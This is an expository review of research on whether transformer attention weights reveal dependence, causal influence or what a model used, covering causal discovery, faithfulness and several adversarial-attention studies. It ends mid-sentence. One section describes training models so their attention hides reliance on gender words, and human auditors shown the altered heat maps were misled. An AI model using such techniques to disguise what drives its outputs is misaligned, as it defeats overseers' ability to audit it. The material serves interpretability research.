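# Attention weights as evidence of conditional dependence and causal influence

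## Attention weights, conditional independence and three meanings of "causal"

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, uses attention to move information from one part of its input to another. The input is a sequence of tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. For each pair of positions in the sequence, the network computes an attention weight, a non-negative number for how much one position draws on the other. These weights are easy to extract and plot as a heat map over a sentence, so people have used them to explain what a model did, and sometimes to support much broader claims.

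Suppose that a model labels a film review as negative and puts its largest attention weight on the word "waste". The weight might tell us about the model, that removing "waste" would change the label. It might tell us about film reviews, that the word and a negative verdict go together even among reviews that are otherwise alike. Or it might tell us what made the verdict negative in the first place. Researchers have defended and disputed each of these readings, and the word "causal" is used in all three. The example comes from *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), whose classifier was a recurrent network (one that processes words in order) with an attention layer on top, rather than a transformer. Jain and Wallace pointed out that presenting weights as explanations assumes that heavily weighted words are responsible for the output, and that as far as they knew nobody had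 formally tested this assumption.

### How a transformer computes attention weights

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer for machine translation. Each position in the sequence carries a vector, and an attention head turns that vector into three others by multiplying it with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. Stack the queries, keys and values of all positions into matrices Q, K and V, and the head computes

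A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Z = AV

where d is the length of a query or key vector. Entry (i, j) of QKᵀ is the dot product of position i's query with position j's key, a score for how well the two match. The softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides them by their sum, so every row of the attention matrix A adds up to 1. Row i of Z, the head's output at position i, is then an average of the value vectors, with row i of A as the weights. The division by √d is housekeeping. If the components of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that for large d the softmax would end up in a region where training has almost no gradient to work with.

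Attention weights need careful interpretation because each weight is a share of its row's total, so it can rise merely because the scores of other positions in the row fell. Each weight also multiplies a value vector, so a weight of 0.6 on a vector close to zero adds less to the output than a weight of 0.1 on a long one.

Each transformer layer runs several attention heads in parallel (eight in the original), each with its own matrices, and another learned matrix mixes their outputs. The original encoder stacks six layers, and each layer also has a small feed-forward network that processes every position separately. Attention and the feed-forward network each have a residual path that adds the step's input to its output, so a position's vector passes to the next layer even where attention contributes nothing. After a few layers, the vector at the position of "waste" holds a mixture of the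 word itself and information gathered from other positions, so a large attention weight on that position is only partly a weight on the word.

In a paper about translation quality, Vaswani and colleagues mentioned as a side benefit that attention "could yield more interpretable models", and observed that many heads seemed to follow the syntax and meaning of the sentence. Researchers later asked what exactly one would be interpreting.

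### Dependence and conditional dependence

One candidate is statistical dependence between the tokens. Information theory measures it by mutual information:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log( p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) )

The sum runs over all pairs of values. It compares how often x and y occur together with how often they would do so if X and Y had nothing to do with each other, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Conditional mutual information (CMI) asks the same thing once a third variable is known:

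I(X;Y|Z) = Σ p(x,y,z) log( p(x,y|z) / (p(x|z) p(y|z)) )

(From here on, Z is a third variable, not the output of a head.) The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z) is zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. An equivalent form is easier to calculate by hand: I(X;Y|Z) = H(X,Z) + H(Y,Z) − H(Z) − H(X,Y,Z), where H is the entropy, the average uncertainty −Σ p log p.

Two variables can be independent and yet completely dependent given a third. *Anatomy of a Bit* (James, Ellison and Crutchfield, 2011) uses the exclusive-or, or xor, as an example. Let X and Y be two fair coins with values 0 and 1, and let Z = X xor Y, which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. The four outcomes for (X, Y, Z) are (0,0,0), (0,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,0), all equally likely. X gives no information about Y, so I(X;Y) = 0. But once Z is known, X determines Y. The entropies H(X,Z) and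 H(Y,Z) are 2 bits each, H(Z) is 1 bit and H(X,Y,Z) is 2 bits, so I(X;Y|Z) = 2 + 2 − 1 − 2 = 1 bit, the maximum for two binary variables.

The opposite happens with a common cause. Let Z be a fair coin flip and let X and Y be the reports of two witnesses, who are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently. Their reports agree 82% of the time, so I(X;Y) ≈ 0.32 bits. Given the result of the flip, one report provides no further information about the other, so I(X;Y|Z) = 0.

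An attention matrix holds one number per pair of positions, but conditional dependence always involves at least one more variable. Anyone who reads the matrix as a table of conditional dependences therefore has to specify what each pair is conditioned on. Conditioning on all the other tokens, for example, can change which numbers should be large compared with conditioning only on those already generated.

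This reading of attention weights would be valuable if it held up, because conditional mutual information (CMI) is hard to estimate in other ways. In *Conditional Mutual Information Neural Estimator*, Molavipour, Bassi and Skoglund (2019) note that an estimator needs samples of X for a fixed value of Z, and that it becomes less accurate as the number of dimensions grows. With continuous data the same value z rarely occurs twice, so they use samples from its nearest neighbours. With text, where Z might be the rest of a paragraph, the exact context almost never repeats.

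For continuous variables with linear relations there is a cheap substitute, the partial correlation. Regress X on Z, regress Y on Z, and correlate what is left over, as *Evaluating Independence and Conditional Independence Measures* (2022) describes it. For three variables this comes to

r(X,Y|Z) = ( r(X,Y) − r(X,Z) r(Y,Z) ) / √( (1 − r(X,Z)²) (1 − r(Y,Z)²) )

where r(X,Y) is the ordinary correlation. If X and Y each correlate with Z at 0.8 and with each other at 0.64, the numerator is zero, and Z accounts for the whole association. If they correlate with each other at 0.8, a partial correlation of 0.16 / 0.36 ≈ 0.44 remains.

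When the variables are jointly Gaussian, the partial correlation r settles the CMI exactly, an identity that *Efficient Neighborhood Selection for Gaussian Graphical Models* (2015) gives for any set of conditioning variables:

I(X;Y|Z) = −½ ln(1 − r²)

The unit is now the nat (about 1.44 bits), and r ≈ 0.44 gives 0.11 nats. In the Gaussian case, a partial correlation of zero means conditional independence (CI), so a CI test needs only a table of ordinary correlations.

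Outside the Gaussian case the identity can fail badly. In the xor example every pair of variables is independent, so all three ordinary correlations are zero. The partial correlation is therefore also zero, and the identity returns 0 where the true value is 1 bit. *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (2026) applies the identity to embedding vectors, and its Gaussian model covers only those vectors. The measurements that the vectors represent enter through a separate estimate of their CMI. A partial correlation between a network's internal vectors describes those vectors, and concluding that the data are related in the same way requires a further argument.

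### Structural causal models and what CI tests can identify

Even a perfect table of CMI values would leave open which variable acts on which. The usual formal device for that is the structural causal model (SCM). In the version that Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, use, every variable has its own equation,

Xᵢ = fᵢ(direct causes of Xᵢ, Uᵢ)

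with a separate noise term Uᵢ. An arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph. In the linear-Gaussian special case each fᵢ is a weighted sum of the causes plus Gaussian noise. To intervene on a variable is to replace its equation with a value of one's own choosing and leave the other equations alone.

An arrow in a graph is causal if it implies a prediction about experiments. According to *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019), X → Y means that if we hold every other variable in the graph fixed, X and Y will vary together when we force X to vary, but not when we force Y to vary. Dependence has no such direction, since the mutual information I(X;Y) equals I(Y;X).

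Much of the mismatch between dependence and causal influence comes from two patterns in a causal graph, confounders and colliders. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and is typically unmeasured, like the coin behind the witnesses for an observer who has only their reports. It makes the two variables dependent even when neither acts on the other. A collider is a common effect of two variables, X → Z ← Y, like the xor of the two coins. Its causes can be independent at first and become dependent once Z is known.

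Inferring a causal graph from data requires assumptions. The causal Markov assumption holds that, given its direct causes, each variable is independent of every other variable except its direct and indirect effects. Conversely, the faithfulness assumption holds that the data contain no independences beyond those that follow from the graph. Under both assumptions, an independence between two variables in the data justifies removing the edge between them.

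Faithfulness is the less secure of the two assumptions. In *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020) give the noisy xor of two coins as a violation. Both coins cause the result, but the result is independent of each coin on its own. They also cite an example from Hesslow, in which birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly but lower it by preventing pregnancy, which also causes thrombosis. If the two effects cancel, the pill and thrombosis look unrelated. In both linear-Gaussian and discrete models, the parameter settings that produce exact cancellations have measure zero. In finite samples, however, apparent violations are surprisingly common, because a weak dependence is hard to tell from none.

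The PC algorithm, one of the oldest methods of causal discovery, uses the assumptions to infer causal structure from independence tests. Glymour and colleagues run it on a graph with X → Z ← Y and Z → W. PC begins with an edge between every pair of variables. It deletes X–Y because X and Y are independent, then X–W and Y–W because each pair is independent given Z. This leaves X–Z, Y–Z and Z–W. Since X and Y were independent without conditioning on Z, Z must be a collider, so the arrows run from X and Y into Z. The last edge must then point from Z to W, because the opposite arrow would make Z a collider between X and W, and conditioning on Z would not have separated them. On the two coins and their xor, PC would delete all three edges in its first round and return a graph with no edges.

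Even with perfect tests and no violated assumptions, the result is often a set of graphs. *Computer-Aided Experiment Planning toward Causal Discovery in Neuroscience* gives the smallest example, in which X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z all imply that X and Z are dependent but become independent given Y, so no CI test can distinguish them. Such a set is called a Markov equivalence class, and it can be very large, since six variables already allow more than three million causal graphs. PC also assumes that there are no unmeasured confounders. The related FCI algorithm drops that assumption but leaves more ends of edges undecided.

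Glymour and colleagues warn that the edges of a conditional independence graph have no direction and no causal meaning, which bears directly on attention matrices. Such a graph connects any two variables that remain dependent given all the others. In their example, the graph connects X and Y, which have no causal link of any kind, because "all the others" includes the collider Z.

### Where the three readings come apart

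With these definitions, we can ask three separate questions about the film review. The first, about influence in the model, is how much the output changes if someone deletes "waste" or blocks attention to it. The second, about dependence in the data, is whether, among reviews with the same remaining words, those with "waste" are more often negative. The third, about cause in the world, is whether the word helped to produce the verdict. Presumably it did not, because the reviewer's opinion caused both the word and the rating, and deleting "waste" from the published text would not change that opinion.

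The first two questions can have different answers in practice, even for a well-trained model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) give a simple example in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They trained a linear model, without attention, on health survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but deliberately not body mass index (BMI). They then scored all five variables by Shapley values, which are computed by revealing the features to the model one at a time, recording how the expected prediction changes, and averaging over all possible orders. The method has two versions, which treat unrevealed features differently. The interventional version breaks the statistical dependence between revealed and unrevealed features, and it gave BMI a score of exactly zero. The observational version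 keeps that dependence, and it gave BMI credit because BMI carries information about waist circumference.

So BMI had no influence in the model despite a clear dependence in the data. In the same model, higher blood pressure lowered the predicted risk of death, but that influence in the model is not a reason to raise a patient's blood pressure.

Chen and colleagues think neither version is wrong. On loan data, setting an applicant's features to their average values in the order of the interventional scores lowered the model's predicted risk of default much faster than following the observational scores. A rejected applicant would want to know which features affect the bank's model in this way. On gene data, they simulated a drug response from 40 causal genes out of 1,000, and the observational scores recovered more of the true causes. The second result is limited evidence that dependence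 is a good guide to causes, because the experimenters knew beforehand that a gene could be a cause of the response or a correlate of a cause, but never an effect of the response.

Researchers still disagree about the two versions of the Shapley value. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum hold that conditioning on observed features mixes up association and causation, whereas Aas, Jullum and Løland object that the interventional version requires querying the model on inputs that never occur. Attention weights are harder to interpret because, unlike Shapley values, they don't come with a definition of what they measure. They are a by-product of training, and nothing in the formula for A ties them to any of the three quantities.

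### Faithful and plausible explanations

Debates about influence in the model distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility more precisely as the power to convince people of the prediction, regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation is faithful. A heat map that highlights "waste" is very plausible, since a human reader would have looked at the same word.

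Jacovi and Goldberg think that confusing plausible explanations with faithful ones is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending together with a convincing explanation that has little to do with the model's computation. They also argue that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust predictions with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, though none of the maps would show what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg also want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness altogether, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model.

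The available tests of faithfulness also have weaknesses. Jacovi and Goldberg find that they rely on one or another of three assumptions: that models with the same predictions reason in the same way, that a model reasons similarly on similar inputs with similar outputs, or that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other. Heat maps require the third assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg decline to endorse. A network that computes an xor violates it, because neither input contributes independently of the other. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that counterexamples can always be found for any method, and they propose asking how faithful an explanation is for particular models and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. Six years later, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem,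 with different tests leading to different conclusions across tasks and models.

This "faithfulness" is a relation between an explanation and a model. It is unrelated to the faithfulness assumption of causal discovery, which concerns a probability distribution and a causal graph. In the coin example, the joint distribution of the coins and their xor is unfaithful to its causal graph, yet an explanation that attributes an xor network's output to both inputs jointly is fully faithful to the network. Rohekar and colleagues assume faithfulness in the causal discovery sense in order to run CI tests on an attention matrix, and that assumption does not imply that the weights show what the model used.

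## The case that attention weights do not show what a model used

People who explain a prediction with a heat map of attention weights are claiming that the heavily weighted words influenced it. In 2019 Jain and Wallace reasoned that, if this were true, words with large weights should also matter by other measures, and a different distribution of attention should produce a different output. Neither prediction held reliably in the models they tested. Over the next three years other researchers erased inputs, trained models to misdirect attention, and explained why the weights alone don't establish what a model used.

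Even if attention weights often match each input's influence on the output, a reader who has only the weights cannot tell when they do.

### Rank correlations and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace trained classifiers on film reviews, news articles, tweets about drug side effects and hospital discharge summaries. They also trained models for question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Most of the models used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. An attention layer averages these vectors, and the classifier receives only the average. For comparison, they replaced the LSTM with a simple feedforward encoder that processes each word on its own.

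They then ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others. One used gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word while the attention weights stay fixed. The other used how far the output moved when they deleted each word in turn. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On IMDB film reviews, the τ between attention and gradients was about 0.37 for the LSTM. Ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, τ was only about 0.1. Deletion gave similar or slightly lower figures on most of the classification tasks.

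Attention weights correlated much more strongly with gradients when the encoder was feedforward (τ between 0.65 and 0.81 on every classification task), so the weak correlations are not inherent to attention. Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM was the cause, because its vector for any one word can contain information about all the others.

They also conceded that gradients are not ground truth, and that many irrelevant words in a long text add noise to τ. But noise should lower the agreement between gradients and deletion just as much, and on average those two agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by 0.2 or more. This answers the worry about noise well, but attention might still pick out the top few words correctly.

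For the second prediction, Jain and Wallace kept the LSTM's vectors fixed and swapped in other weights. Shuffling the weights at random often changed the output very little, even where one word had held a large share. In the film review with "waste", the median change was 0.006. They then searched for adversarial weights a′, as different as possible from the original weights a, that would leave the output y almost where it was:

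maximise JSD(a′, a) subject to TVD(y′, y) ≤ ε

TVD, the total variation distance, is the change in the predicted probability when there are two classes. They set ε to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are. Its maximum is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, reached when no word has weight in both. For many texts, the JSD came close to this maximum. In the film review, the weight moved from "waste" to "was" and the output stayed at 0.01. The full search looked for several such distributions at once and favored ones that differed from each other.

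The main exception was recognising diabetes in discharge summaries. When the model had predicted diabetes, shifting the attention weights did change the output, probably because a few very specific words indicated the diagnosis.

The adversarial weights prove that the prediction did not depend on one particular heat map, but they don't prove that "waste" was unimportant. The LSTM had passed information between words before the attention layer was applied, so the vector at "was" may have contained much of the information from "waste". Jain and Wallace also admitted that the attention layer might never produce the adversarial weights by itself, an objection that Wiegreffe and Pinter took up in a reply later that year.

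### Erasing inputs until the decision flips

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019), working independently at the same time, set attention an easier test. They tested only whether it correctly ranks the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of which words those vectors represent. Their classifiers sorted Yahoo questions by topic and predicted the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Some attended to whole sentences and others to individual words. To erase an item, Serrano and Smith set its weight to zero and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1. Without rescaling, the layer's output would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never occurred in training.

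Erasing the most attended item usually changed the output more than erasing a random one, and where it did not, the two items' attention weights tended to be close. Both results favour attention. But in the recurrent models that attended to sentences, erasing the most attended sentence left the decision unchanged in more than 85% of documents on each dataset. Serrano and Smith attribute this partly to redundancy, since a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic. A model can use a sentence without needing it, so tests that remove one item at a time will understate influence.

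They therefore erased items from the top of the ranking until the decision flipped, since a good ranking should need few removals. They compared attention with a ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In 10 of their 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, documents where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. Attention usually needed fewer removals than a random order. In several comparisons, the decision on the median document did not flip until nearly every item had been removed, and an explanation that lists hundreds of words is of little use, even if their order is accurate.

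As in Jain and Wallace's experiments, the results depended heavily on the encoder. Decisions flipped sooner with a convolutional encoder, which let each word's vector draw only on nearby words, and much sooner with no encoder, where attention did as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith tested only the final attention layer of text classifiers, so evidence about transformers with many layers has to come from other work, such as later ablation experiments on large language models.

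In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) found that an LSTM's attention weights could be worse than a random ranking at identifying the most influential word, whereas the findings above are consistent with attention being noisy but not misleading. The LSTM predicted whether one thing in a sentence is good or bad for another. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", it attended to the target of the relation rather than to "hurt". For each sentence, they identified the most influential word by masking words one at a time, then went down the attention ranking until they reached it. When the prediction was right, they covered an average of 78% of the attention weight before reaching that word, compared with the 50% expected from a random ranking. They think the small training set, roughly 3,000 examples, contributed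 to this result.

They could repair the fault by also training the attention to match words that human annotators had marked as reasons. With only 100 such annotations, the 78% fell to 12%. On a second dataset, where the marked passages were longer, the same method made the explanations more plausible but not faithful. Crowd workers preferred the new heat maps, but it still took about 17 words and 69% of the attention to reach the most influential word.

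### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, found the adversarial weights unsurprising. There are infinitely many ways to spread attention over a text, so some of them will leave the prediction alone, and nobody would have relied on weights that the model never produces. They wanted a model whose own weights were misleading. To get one, they listed "impermissible" words for each task and added a penalty to the training loss:

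R = −λ log(1 − Σⱼ aⱼmⱼ)

Here mⱼ is 1 if word j is on the list and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the total attention on listed words. With λ = 1, the penalty is 0.69 when those words receive half of the attention and 0.01 when they receive one per cent. The penalty depends only on attention, so the model can still use the words, and keep any accuracy they provide, as long as it attends to them very little.

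Pruthi and colleagues chose tasks in which the listed words were needed for full accuracy. One was to identify a person's gender from a biography, with labels that depended on the pronouns alone. Another was to tell surgeons from other physicians, in data they had skewed so that gender helped. In a third they attached an irrelevant Wikipedia sentence to each film review and put the whole review on the list. They used a model that applies attention directly to word embeddings, a bidirectional LSTM, and BERT, a pretrained transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads. These are some of their results, in per cent, with λ = 1 for the penalty:

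| Model and task | Accuracy without listed words | Accuracy, normal training | Attention on listed words, normal training | Accuracy with penalty | Attention on listed words, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, gender | 66.8 | 100 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 0.8 |
| LSTM, gender | 63.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | < 0.000001 |
| LSTM, occupation | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.7 | < 0.01 |
| LSTM, film reviews | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 61.0 | 0.07 |
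| BERT, gender | 72.8 | 100 | 80.8 | 99.9 | < 0.001 |
| BERT, film reviews | 50.4 | 90.8 | 59.0 | 90.6 | < 0.001 |

The two smaller models lost much accuracy only on the film reviews, and Pruthi and colleagues suspect that these models had too few parameters to meet both demands. The BERT figures are averages over heads. An auditor might inspect each head separately, so Pruthi and colleagues also penalised whichever head attended most to the listed words. On the gender task, that head's attention to them fell from 99.7% to less than 0.0001%, and accuracy stayed at 99.8%. Attention was harder to manipulate in English-to-German translation, where cutting the attention on the matching source words from 20.6% to 1.1% lowered the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, from 24.4 to 20.6.

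The models still used the pronouns despite the penalty, but in different ways. When Pruthi and colleagues set the LSTM's remaining attention on pronouns to zero, it still identified the gender correctly more than 99% of the time, because the recurrent connections had already copied the information to neighbouring words. The embedding model has no such connections, and the same change reduced its accuracy to about 50%. Its vectors for the pronouns had grown much longer during training, which made up for the tiny weights. Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector might have revealed that the embedding model relied on the pronouns, but would not have revealed this for the LSTM.

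Pruthi and colleagues also showed heat maps from the surgeon-or-physician task to three graduate students. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention and none when they saw manipulated attention, though both models relied on gender. They rated the manipulated maps almost as trustworthy as the originals, at 2.67 against 3.00 on a scale of 1 to 4. Three people are a very small sample, although they agreed with each other almost perfectly.

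Given these experiments, low attention on a word does not prove that a model ignored it, especially when the model's owner has a reason to hide something. But the experiments do not show that ordinary training produces misleading weights. The normally trained models in the table put between half and nearly all of their attention on the listed words, as expected if the weights reflect what the models used.

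*Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) has a similar title to Jain and Wallace's paper, but it is evidence about whether highlighted image regions help people, not about softmax attention weights. The study divided 180 people into nine groups and tested how well they could predict the successes and failures of VGG-16, a convolutional network, in classifying photographs of birds. Five groups saw "attention" maps made with methods such as Grad-CAM and LIME, and did no better than a group without explanations.

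### Why different weights can give the same output

A small example shows why adversarial weights are so easy to find. Suppose that an attention head looks at three positions, "waste", "awful" and "film", with weights 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Let "waste" and "awful" both have the value vector (−2, 1), and let "film" have (0, 1). The head's output is

0.7 · (−2, 1) + 0.1 · (−2, 1) + 0.2 · (0, 1) = (−1.6, 1)

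Swapping the first two weights leaves the output at (−1.6, 1), and since later layers receive only this vector, the prediction cannot change. But the darkest word on the heat map is now "awful". If the two vectors are nearly equal, the swap changes the output only slightly, and recurrent encoders seem to produce such vectors. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Mohankumar and colleagues that explains the failures of attention in LSTMs by the similarity of their hidden vectors.

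Different attention weights can give the same prediction even when the word vectors are not similar. In Jain and Wallace's two-class models, the classifier turns the averaged vector into a single number, so each word in effect has a score, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of the scores. Take three words with scores 0, 1 and 2. The weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) give an average of 1, and so do (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0.05, 0.9, 0.05). Only an average at one of the extremes, 0 or 2, rules out other weights, because all the weight must then be on one word. This would explain the diabetes exception if only a few words in a discharge summary had high scores and the model had put most of its attention on them.

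Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved a general version for transformer heads. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. Let the input have n positions, let the value vectors have length d, and let T be the matrix of value vectors after the layer's output projection. For one position with weights a, the output is aT. Adding c to the weights leaves the output unchanged if cT = 0, and the new weights still sum to 1 if the entries of c sum to 0. The rank of T is at most d, so at least n − d independent directions for c satisfy cT = 0. The condition on the sum removes at most one of them, leaving at least n − d − 1. Softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough step in any of these remaining directions keeps them positive and gives different valid weights with the same output.

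In BERT, d is 64, so this applies to every input of 66 tokens or more. An input of 512 tokens leaves at least 447 free directions for each position in each head. If nearly all the weight is on one token, however, the weights can move only a short distance in most of these directions before another token's weight falls below zero.

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that cannot affect the output and called the rest effective attention. In BERT the two are identical for inputs of fewer than 64 tokens and become less correlated as inputs get longer. Raw attention in the middle layers peaks sharply on the token that separates sentences. The peak disappears in effective attention, so that peak did not contribute to the output. However, effective attention weights can be negative, in which case they can no longer be read as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*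 (2024) treats non-identifiability as a real problem for long inputs and proposes a different correction that keeps the weights a probability distribution.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) pointed out a gap in the proof in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*. Brunner and colleagues considered only how a head uses its weights, not whether it can compute them. A head's scores are dot products of queries and keys, so the rank of the score matrix cannot exceed the dimension of the key vectors, however long the input. Some alternative attention matrices would need scores of higher rank, which no queries and keys could produce. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than the proof suggested, though still not unique in general.

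Even without that gap, people can read too much into non-identifiability. A trained model computes exactly one attention matrix for a given input, and two matrices that produce the same output can produce different outputs once a token is removed. In the example above, erasing "waste" and rescaling the other weights moves the output from (−1.6, 1) to about (−0.67, 1) with the original weights, but only to about (−1.56, 1) with the swapped weights. The weights were therefore informative about the effect of an erasure even though the output did not determine them. Non-identifiability does rule out the inference that the model made its prediction because the weights were these and not others.

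Brunner and colleagues also measured how much BERT mixes its input words, using gradients to trace each word's share in each internal vector. The share of the word at the vector's own position shrank from layer to layer, but it usually remained the largest.

### Why a weight cannot separate help from harm

Softmax weights are never negative, so a word can receive a large weight whether it supported the prediction or counted against it. The direction of its effect depends on the value vector and on what later layers do with it. Liu and colleagues give the example of a Yelp review that the model classifies as negative, although it mentions both "good service" and "horrible garbage". "Good service" pushes the model towards a positive label, but both phrases receive positive weights, so a reader of the heat map would take both as reasons for the negative label.

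Their test takes the word (or image region) with the largest weight, removes it and calculates

ΔC = confidence with the word − confidence without it

where confidence is the probability that the model gives to its original label. If ΔC is negative, the supposed main reason was holding the prediction back, and the explanation counts as a violation. The results are averages over three methods of removal, which were to cut the word out, to set its attention to zero, or to replace it with a neutral mask. Liu and colleagues applied the test to raw attention and to attention multiplied by its gradient, which can be negative. To find out which part of the gradient helped, they also tried its size and its sign separately. The table gives the share of violations on Yelp reviews, on AG News articles and on VQA 2.0, a set of questions about images:

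| Explanation | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

If the sign of ΔC were random, the share would be 0.5, and raw attention on VQA 2.0 was not far from that. The test ignores the size of ΔC, so a tiny rise in confidence counts as much as a large one. The Yelp result therefore does not show that the top word strongly opposed the verdict in a third of reviews.

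The two middle rows point to separate faults in raw attention, which lacks a sign and often ranks the wrong word first. Multiplying by the sign keeps the same word at the top and corrects only its direction, which removes about half of the violations on Yelp. Multiplying by the size cannot correct a direction, but it can move a different word to the top, and this removes at least as many violations on all three datasets.

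Jain and Wallace took absolute values of gradients and output changes, so their correlations did not penalise attention for lacking signs. Serrano and Smith ranked items by signed gradients, which removes items that support the current decision first, while ranking by attention removes items regardless of whether they support or oppose it. This difference probably explains some of the gradient ranking's advantage.

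Multiplying by the gradient only partly solves the problem. Liu and colleagues found more violations in transformers than in simpler attention models, and for almost every method they tested, violations became more common as they added layers.

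## The case that attention weights can explain a prediction

Within six months, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*, arguing that Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights reveal little about the attention of a trained model. Other researchers accepted that raw weights can mislead, but noted that a word's contribution also depends on other factors, and built measures that include them. Both defenses partly succeed, although the measures that agree best with a model's behavior rely less and less on the weights.

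### Objections to the adversarial weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the earlier paper's finding that attention correlates weakly with gradients and with deletion, calling it convincing. They objected only to the adversarial weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that a prediction can have more than one explanation. Many different sets of weights can give the same output, particularly for film reviews that average 179 words, but this does not make the model's own set false or meaningless. If an explanation only has to be plausible, there is no reason to expect a single one, and the proper test would be to ask people, which Jain and Wallace had not done. If a heat map is meant to show which words were responsible for the output, Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that very different maps for the same output are a problem. Their objection therefore supports attention weights as plausible explanations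 better than as faithful ones.

They also argued that weights altered after training do not belong to a trained model. Training adjusts the attention layer together with the rest of the network, and the reason to trust the weights is that this training led the model to attend to particular words. Jain and Wallace also searched for new weights separately for each text, and it is unclear whether a single set of parameters could produce them all. A stronger refutation would be an adversarial model that makes the same predictions as the original across a whole dataset while attending to different words.

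### Four tests of trained attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests on bidirectional LSTMs and the two-class tasks of the original paper. In the first, they trained models with equal attention weights on all words. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for diabetes, from 0.94 to 0.90 for telling chronic from acute anemia, and from 0.90 to 0.88 for IMDB reviews. It fell by less than 0.01 on two news datasets and on SST, which contains single sentences from film reviews. They dropped the news datasets, because a model that doesn't need attention is a poor test of whether attention explains anything, and kept SST as a borderline case. The result is also evidence against using a heat map of attention weights to explain such a news classifier, since attention adds almost nothing to its performance.

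Next, they trained eight models from different random starting values to find out how much attention changes without an adversary. It hardly changed on SST but changed a great deal for patients without diabetes. The 
second result makes the adversarial weights for those patients look less remarkable, but it is also a problem for the defence of attention as explanation, because ordinary retraining produces a different heat map of the same discharge summary. The retrained models may have relied on different words, but the test cannot show whether they did.

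For the third test they replaced the LSTM with a simple network that processes each word separately, and fixed the weights with which it averages the words. These are the F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
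| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it had learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the weights encode a kind of word importance that does not depend on one model. This is good evidence that attention weights are not arbitrary, but it is evidence about dependence in the data. The weights pick out words that help predict the label, but the LSTM could still have obtained the same information from the vectors of neighbouring words.

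The last row of the table comes from their fourth test, in which they trained the adversarial model that they thought the original argument lacked. For each text, its training loss was

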